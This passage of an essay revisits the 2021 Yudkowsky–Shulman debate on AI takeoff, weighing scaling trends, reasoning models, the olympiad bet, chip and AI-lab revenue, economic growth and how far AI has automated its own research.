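Yudkowsky accepted GPT-3 as noticeable evidence in favor of people who had trusted the trend. But he compared betting on trends to picking up pennies in front of a steamroller, because a forecaster gains a little credit each time the trend continues and loses much more when it stops. He said that the rising clock speeds of processors impressed everyone in 2000. When the speeds stopped rising, people could still claim that Moore's law held by plotting something else, but home computers did not improve nearly as much between 2010 and 2020 as between 1990 and 2000.

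He feared that people would treat AI in the same way. A company could announce a model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in which only a small part of the network processed each word. If it did something impressive, enthusiasts would credit scaling, although the model had used much less computation than its size suggested. Shulman replied that the experiments behind the scaling laws had kept the network's design fixed, so they could not be used to predict how such a model would perform.

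### The estimate for GPT-4

Yudkowsky then tried the method himself. GPT-3 had cost about $12 million to train, and by May 2022 it would be two years old. He supposed someone would spend ten times as much on GPT-4. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, they would be four times as efficient after two years, making GPT-4 equivalent to a model trained with 40 times GPT-3's computation.

Shulman corrected the rate of improvement. OpenAI's measurements of image recognition, which Ngo later cited, gave a doubling time of about 16 months, so efficiency would grow by a factor of 2^(24/16), or 2.8, over 24 months. Multiplying by ten gives 28, which Yudkowsky rounded to "30x". By the scaling law above, that lowers the loss by about 15%.

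Neither man could say from this what GPT-4 would be able to do. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been terribly surprised if GPT-4 had followed the trend on benchmarks without seeming much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman answered that people's judgements of how much sense a model makes correlated well with benchmark results, and he expected this to continue.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had cost more than $100 million, so Yudkowsky's guess about spending was close. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, not counting gains from better algorithms. OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

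Few users could have mistaken GPT-4 for GPT-3 in conversation, so Shulman's expectation held up. But some of the difference came from training GPT-4 to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and the scaling law doesn't cover that kind of training.

The trend had held over eight or nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which made Shulman "pretty confident of the next couple" but not of ten more. He already expected some of the scaling laws to contradict one another eventually. Yudkowsky thought the trend was more likely to break somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-6 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

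GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, fits both remarks. It probably used around ten times as much computation as GPT-4, and nearly three orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. Many users found it only modestly better, and it was so expensive to run that OpenAI stopped offering it to developers through its API that July. But by then companies had found another way to use computation to make models more capable.

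### The sign both men accepted

When Yudkowsky asked Shulman what would show that they were in the Eliezerverse, Shulman named "huge kinks in loss graphs on automated programming/Putnam problems". The Putnam is an annual mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. It is so hard that the median score is often only one or two points out of 120.

Shulman added that the kink had to come from a local discovery rather than from scaling up inputs, and that the discovery had to have a much bigger impact than "things like Transformers". The transformer, invented at Google in 2017, is the network design that modern language models use. Christiano had estimated that an older design, with continuing small fixes, lagged behind it by a factor of about three. On that estimate, Shulman's discovery would have to cut computation by far more than a factor of three.

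Yudkowsky agreed that huge kinks were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's, but he didn't accept all the conditions. He doubted that a sharp drop in the loss would require something much bigger than the transformer. He also declined to predict kinks within three years specifically, saying they would become more likely as the end approached. A discovery about as important as the transformer could therefore satisfy Yudkowsky's version of the test but not Shulman's.

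Test scores are also an imperfect way to look for kinks. Shulman spoke of loss, while most later results are percentages of problems solved, which can jump even when the underlying ability has risen smoothly. A model that gets each step of a 20-step proof right 90% of the time will complete about 12% of such proofs. If its accuracy on each step rises to 99%, it will complete about 82%.

### Mathematics and programming since 2021

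The best candidate for a kink in AI progress is o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which OpenAI introduced on 12 September 2024, almost three years after the conversation. A reasoning model is a language model trained by trial and error, on problems with checkable answers, to write out a long chain of working before it answers.

In its first results for o1, OpenAI reported that the model solved 74% of the problems on average on a 2024 qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, while GPT-4o, the company's leading model until then, solved 12%. In competitive programming, OpenAI rated o1 better than 89% of human competitors and GPT-4o better than 11%.

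The table follows mathematics from the year after the 2021 chats to the end of 2025. The developers reported most of these results themselves.

| Date | System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Google's Minerva | MATH, a set of school competition problems | 50%; forecasters had expected about 13% |
| July 2024 | DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 28 points of 42, one short of gold; took up to three days |
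| September 2024 | o1 | Qualifying exam for the US olympiad | 74%, against 12% for GPT-4o |
| July 2025 | Unreleased models from OpenAI and Google | International Mathematical Olympiad | 35 points, enough for gold, in the normal time |
| November 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Putnam of 2024 | 118 points of 120; the best human had 90 |
| December 2025 | AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom | Putnam of 2025 | All 12 problems, some after the exam's time limit |

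Minerva's result shows that forecasters could be badly surprised even before o1 appeared. In 2021, Cotra had suggested betting on the MATH benchmark, and Christiano had proposed forecasting results on such tests from the trend with model size. Yudkowsky said he would rather bet on several trends. He expected some of them to break upwards but did not know which, and the trend on MATH did so within a year.

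Progress was also very fast in 2025. In March, researchers at the testing project MathArena gave leading public models the US olympiad problems, which require full proofs, and none scored more than 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had just released, then scored about 24%. Four months later, two companies had models that could win gold at the international competition.

Yudkowsky predicted that the time AI takes to go from barely able to do something to better than any human would keep getting shorter, as it had from chess to Go. Mathematics fits this prediction, since AI went from its first weak results on the MATH benchmark to an olympiad gold in only about four years. But Christiano was also right, because he had said that going from the level of an average high-school student to that of an olympiad medallist would take years, not decades.

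### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a question about mathematics on which they disagreed. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave a less than 8% chance that an AI built before the competition would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, under conditions that included a time limit. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he identified by a rule based on the problems' subjects.

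Yudkowsky won. A reader later reported that the prediction market on the question had resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation. Neither OpenAI's model nor Google's solved the hardest problem in 2025. AlphaProof had solved the sixth problem in 2024, but under Christiano's rule the hardest that year was the third, which it failed to solve.

Christiano counted a win for Yudkowsky as one bit of evidence, or a factor of two. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one. One reader thought even two to one was far too strong for a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's view very much.

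He had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He said he would raise both estimates by less if the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

But *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* also explains why the outcome is weak evidence about how well extending trends works. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extend, had received little investment, and wasn't worth much money. Christiano had always allowed for jumps under such conditions. He saw the bet mainly as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

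The medal also shouldn't count as separate evidence from o1. The winning systems of 2025 were reasoning models, so the gold came largely from the same discovery.

### Were reasoning models a kink?

Yudkowsky's supporters can say that o1 improved because of a new training method, not a much larger network. One company announced the method before its rivals, and scores in mathematics and programming, the two subjects Shulman had named, rose sharply within one generation of models. A forecaster who extrapolated from earlier models would have predicted scores that were far too low.

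Broader measures also show faster progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are nearer four months, which would still be an acceleration.

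Epoch's estimated date for the start of the acceleration is five months before o1's release, but this is only weak evidence against o1 as the cause. The record advances only when a better model appears, so a jump in September can shift the estimated start back to the spring.

Shulman's condition about inputs supports the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's own graphs showed o1's accuracy rising steadily with the amount of computation used to train it by trial and error, and also with the amount it used on each answer. Reasoning models made a new kind of scaling worthwhile. Whether that counts as scaling up inputs is partly a matter of definition, since someone first had to discover how to make the extra computation useful.

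Shulman's condition about size is easier to apply. He had asked for an advance much bigger than the transformer, and Epoch researchers estimated in 2025 that reasoning was about as big as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

OpenAI's o1 built on a finding known since 2022, that models do better when they write out their working. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1. That is at the short end of the lead Shulman expected.

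In practical programming, the new method wasn't even clearly ahead at first. On a test that asks models to repair real software, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored 49% in October 2024, and OpenAI gave almost the same figure for o1. (OpenAI has since abandoned the test because of faulty problems and because models had seen some of them in training, so only the lack of a large gap means much.)

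The broader trends sped up but did not jump suddenly. If progress on Epoch's index became 90% faster, each year since has brought about 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old rate, far less than the ten that Shulman gave as an example of a drastic jump.

On balance, reasoning models broke the trend in competition mathematics, and Yudkowsky deserves some credit for expecting breaks of that kind. But they fell short of the sign Shulman described. They also fell well short of AGI, and firms have had two years to put o1 and its successors to work, which a jump straight to AGI would not have allowed. A later discovery could still take AI over the threshold Yudkowsky has in mind, even if the trend is steady until then.

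## Whether growth speeds up before AI takes over its own research

Companies have bought enormous amounts of AI in the two years since o1, as Shulman expected. In 2021, based partly on the stock market, he forecast huge growth in the use of AI chips and a net gain for the buyers. Nvidia's share price had risen more than 50-fold since 2014, and investors valued the company at over twice as much as Intel, though Intel had about three times Nvidia's sales. Shulman thought Nvidia would need "more crazy growth" to justify that price, though not a singularity, and that a rival might still displace it.

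### Chips, and what people use them for

In the quarter when the two men talked, Nvidia's data-centre business, which sells most of its AI chips, took in about $2.9 billion. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it took in $107.6 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Sales grew 37-fold, doubling about once a year for five years. Growth has also sped up recently. Nvidia's total revenue for the same quarter rose 62% in 2025 (Nvidia, 2025) and 103% in 2026.

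The companies that run the largest clouds provide more than half of the money for data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta raised their combined capital spending from roughly $130 billion in 2021 to about $400 billion in 2025, and early in 2026 they announced plans for more than $600 billion. These totals include warehouses and offices. Local opposition has stopped some construction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of $85 billion in American data-centre projects cancelled over three years, but Nvidia sells more than that to data centres in a single quarter.

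Shulman was right about chip sales, but this is little evidence against Yudkowsky's view, since he doubted only that the chips would do much for the economy. They argued over Yudkowsky's example of AI companions, which he called "waifutech" after the anime slang for a fictional wife. Shulman said that Hollywood and video games were much bigger than anime, that software was bigger still, and that logistics at Amazon and Walmart was another large market. Yudkowsky thought it too optimistic to expect people to use the technology as a sane person would hope.

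The sales figures support Shulman. Appfigures, a firm that tracks app sales, expected dedicated companion apps to earn about $120 million in 2025. Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, took in $4.59 billion that year, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Some people use ordinary chatbots for company, so the comparison understates spending on AI companionship, but probably not by enough to reverse the result.

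A better objection to Yudkowsky's example is that writing software is one of the best-selling uses of AI. Financial Express' *OpenAI's annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recent growth partly to strong demand for its coding tools. AI laboratories use the same tools to build their next models, so the tools are part of one of the core production loops Yudkowsky thought AI would mostly miss.

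### Whether the buyers gained

It is harder to tell whether chip buyers have gained. AI laboratories use much of the hardware and have to recover its cost from their customers. The table shows the revenue of the two largest laboratories, in billions of dollars. Anthropic's yearly rate is the quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's yearly rate | OpenAI's run rate |
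|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 21.4 at the end of the year |
| January–March 2026 | 4.7 | 19 | Over 25 at the end of February |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 46 | – |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 68 | About 50 in September |

Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) reports the first-quarter figures, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports those for the next two quarters. Quarterly figures in a prospectus are usually unaudited, but the company is legally responsible for them.

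OpenAI's run rates are also unaudited and come from press reports. The first two are from The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* (2026). The September figure corrects earlier reports of $70 billion. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), investors had counted OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, then added 70% growth to a starting figure of $40 billion. A $20 billion error is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single run rate.

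Anthropic came close to covering its costs. It made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 and, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports, slipped back into an operating loss in the third quarter after a profitable second one. The third-quarter loss was $567 million. Over nine months the losses come to about 4% of revenue, which is small for a company growing this fast. (Its net loss of $104 billion comes mostly from changes in the accounting value of notes that investors can convert into shares.)

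But Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The company can afford this only if sales keep growing quickly, and growth has slowed, from 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters to 1.5-fold between the second and third. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for the company's products is nearing saturation.

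Hardware spending also far exceeds the revenue meant to pay for it. Nvidia's data-centre sales are about $430 billion a year, nearly four times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of those chips earn money in other ways, such as when Meta uses them to choose advertisements, but much of the spending will pay off only if more customers arrive. Shulman's claim that buyers would gain is therefore plausible for chips already in use, but it is too early to tell whether it holds for those on order.

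The laboratories' customers have gained too, mostly in ways that don't appear in company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers asked people how much money they would want to give up chatbots. The answers imply that consumers benefit by well over what the AI companies earn.

Businesses report less. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 39% of respondents said AI had affected their company's operating profit, and most of those put the effect at under 5% of profit. The US Census Bureau found that fewer than 4% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and about 10% two years later. It then widened the question to cover any business function, and the share was around 18%. Most American firms still weren't using AI at the end of 2025. The survey counts small and large firms equally, though, so it probably understates how much of the economy uses AI.

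### Translation as a test case

Yudkowsky named one use of AI where he would look for growth to speed up, "universal translators that finally work". He had already expected them in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, because a network that understood so much ought to translate well. Poor countries stood to gain a great deal. Shulman put the existing translation industry at tens of billions of dollars and said teaching English was a bigger business.

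Machine translation has since become good, at least between major languages, and anyone with a recent phone can use it to hold a slow conversation in a language they don't speak. Yudkowsky's harder test remains open, which is whether translation helps people work across borders and adds to world output.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu found that American sellers' exports to Latin American customers on eBay rose by about 11% after the site introduced a better translation system for those customers in 2014. This is some evidence for Shulman's view that better translation would make trade easier, although selling a camera abroad takes much less conversation than working for a foreign company.

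The clearest effect on labour so far is on translators. Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated in 2025 that Google Translate had reduced the number of translation jobs in the United States by about 28,000 since 2010. Their estimate doesn't measure the gains to everyone else, which may be smaller than either man imagined. A builder who can talk to a foreign employer through his phone still needs a visa, which is the kind of obstacle Yudkowsky had in mind. Remote work needs no visa, so the gains should be larger for outsourcing, Shulman's example. But language models can also do much of the routine office work that companies outsource, so a firm that could now hire a bookkeeper abroad may use a chatbot instead.

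If translation has raised world output, the effect is too small to see. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.3% in 2024 and about the same in 2025, below the 3.7% average of the two decades before the pandemic.

### Investment in AI and use of AI

American growth has been ordinary too, at 2.8% in 2024 and a little over 2% in 2025. Economists disagree about how much of it came from AI, and most of the disagreement is about investment.

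Jason Furman, a former White House economist, calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US output in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. Without them, he found, the economy would have grown at a yearly rate of 0.1%. Goldman Sachs' chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that AI investment had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025. The two findings differ mainly because of imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $7 billion of that goes on equipment made in Taiwan, American GDP rises by $3 billion. Furman also acknowledged that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have encouraged other investment.

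The equipment still adds to output in the countries that make it, and it can strongly lift an economy that specialises in it. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's advanced chips, grew by more than 8% in 2025, its fastest rate in 15 years. But Taiwan accounts for less than 1% of world output, so its growth barely affects world growth.

Building a data centre adds to GDP once, whether or not anyone finds a good use for it. Shulman's argument was about the gains from using AI, which are still hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues report a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. That output gain is about a quarter of a percentage point a year, too small to distinguish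 from ordinary variation.

Executives may not notice small gains spread over thousands of employees, and the survey came before most of the growth in Anthropic's sales. But its results are consistent with the studies of programmers, in which large gains in code led to much smaller gains in finished software.

The record to date therefore fits Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary growth. It also fits Shulman's claim that a lot of value would appear before AGI, at least if the two laboratories' combined rate of $118 billion a year counts as a lot. The dispute is about how much the economy grows before AI takes over its own research, and since that hasn't happened yet, neither man has been proved wrong.

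### How far AI has taken over AI research

The laboratories' own measures rose steeply in 2026. Anthropic said that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Cunningham and colleagues cite two more figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with people's, its best model in April 2026 made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

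OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day would come to $150,000 a year, about what many engineers earn. Willison guesses that spending rose fastest when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

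Most of these figures measure how much the laboratories use AI, which could rise a long way without AI progress speeding up. A researcher who spends $600 a day on agents may be using them to run ten experiments that she would once have rightly skipped. Anthropic's total staff grew by about 170% in the year to September. Many of the new people presumably work in sales or support, but a company that could do without human researchers would have less reason to hire so fast.

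METR tested this more directly, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over the course of the contest, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models the highly tuned program and up to $10,000 each. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the agents have made only small contributions so far.

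Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it clears them quickly and then stops being useful until someone builds a taller one. In that case, a burst of AI-made improvements would be little evidence of how long the improvements will continue. But each new model is a taller robot, so continued progress depends on whether the fruit from the low branches is enough to build the next one.

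### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Shulman and Yudkowsky both assumed that once AI could do AI research as well as people, an explosion would follow quickly. Cunningham and colleagues show that it might not, because improvements may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Progress would then slow down even with no people involved. They therefore ask whether there would be a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more researchers or chips.

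They find that this requires

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

where *r* is how strongly research effort improves algorithms, *e* is how strongly better AI adds to research effort, and *c* is how strongly better algorithms improve AI. They set *r* at 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI with Epoch's index of capabilities and put *c* at 6.5, which means that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to the index. The condition then holds if *e* is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

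If one extra point makes research 15% more productive, that in time makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more point, and the process repeats. If each point makes research only 9% more productive, the first point leads to a bit more than half a point, then a third of a point, and the effect of the original improvement fades.

The 9% is the economists' own estimate. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company's models gained 16 points on the index between February 2025, when it released its first coding agent, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is 9% per point. To reach 15%, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

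There are good reasons to think 9% is too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and writing code is only part of research. In METR's survey of technical workers, who mostly don't work at AI laboratories, the reported gain was between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would be only 2–4% a point.

But 9% is also an average over the whole period, and the gains probably came late. Studies from early 2025 found no clear benefit, and one trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points brought a 19% gain, which is above the threshold. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. So the estimate is some evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining in mid-2026, but very little evidence about whether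 it will be in 2028.

Money may also limit the loop, which supports Shulman's view. Laboratories need chips for experiments as well as for training, and about 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on runs other than the final training of a model. Nvidia's data-centre sales equal about 0.36% of world output, and would exceed 11% if they doubled every year for another five years. If research keeps needing more chips on that scale, companies could hardly pay for them unless AI were already earning enormous sums, so the economic gains would have to come first.

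Cunningham and colleagues also describe a possibility that would support Yudkowsky's forecast. AI may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster, and much more slowly at tasks like managing a hotel or persuading a planning committee. AI research could then accelerate sharply while the economy barely changed. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected a similar order of events because he thought general intelligence had a threshold. In this model the order results from AI improving unevenly across tasks, so his forecast about GDP could be right even if there is no such threshold.

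### How long the economy would need

In his commentary on *Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky (2021) objected to Christiano's statement that a slow takeoff means a larger impact "sooner". He argued that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects later than he did, and that the effects come sooner only relative to superintelligence. This makes the question easier to put into numbers, because we can compare how long AI will take to become a large part of the economy with how long AI research will still need people.

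At their latest rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $118 billion a year. World output is about $120 trillion, so their share is 0.1%. AI revenue would have to grow 100-fold to reach 10%, the lower end of Christiano's forecast for the whole computing industry. If it grows by a factor of *k* each year, that takes ln 100 ÷ ln *k* years.

| Yearly growth of AI revenue | Share of world output after one year | After two years | After three years | Years to reach 10% |
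|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1% | 10% | – | 2.0 |
| 4.6-fold | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Threefold | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.7% | 4.2 |
| Twofold | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.6 |

Anthropic grew slightly faster than tenfold in 2025, and its latest quarterly growth would amount to 4.6-fold over a year. OpenAI has grown at a threefold annual pace since the end of 2025, which is also the typical figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite for AI companies. The calculation leaves out other sellers of AI, such as Google. If the true starting share is 0.2%, threefold growth would bring it to 10% about eight months earlier. Growth in world output would delay that by a couple of months.

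If AI takes over its own research within about two years, by late 2028, Yudkowsky is likely to be right about GDP, because at threefold growth AI revenue would still be under 1% of world output. If AI research needs people for another five years or more, there is time for the boom that Shulman thought possible, unless growth falls well below threefold. If the takeover happens in between, the outcome depends on whether the industry grows more like Anthropic in 2025 or OpenAI in 2026.

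Forecasts of the remaining time vary widely, and it is hard to say which is most reliable. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Forecasters in an August 2025 METR study considered a less extreme outcome, that growth in the effective computing power behind AI would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Clark knows more about what the laboratories can do. The superforecasters have better forecasting records, but they answered before most of the following year's progress.

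AI revenue is only a rough guide to AI's effect on output. Suppose a company sells $100 million of services a year and replaces staff who cost $50 million with AI that costs $20 million. AI revenue rises by $20 million, but the company still sells the same services, so total output rises only if the former staff find other work. If they produce another $50 million in their new jobs, output rises by two and a half times the AI revenue. A 10% share could therefore accompany either a great boom or mass unemployment with ordinary growth.

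Even if every dollar of AI revenue added a dollar to output, people would notice the boom late. If that revenue tripled every year, AI would add about 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year and 0.6 in the second, which statisticians could easily miss. It would add 1.8 in the third year and more than five in the fourth. Ordinary growth in 2027 and 2028 would therefore not be evidence against Shulman's view, unless AI had taken over its own research by then.
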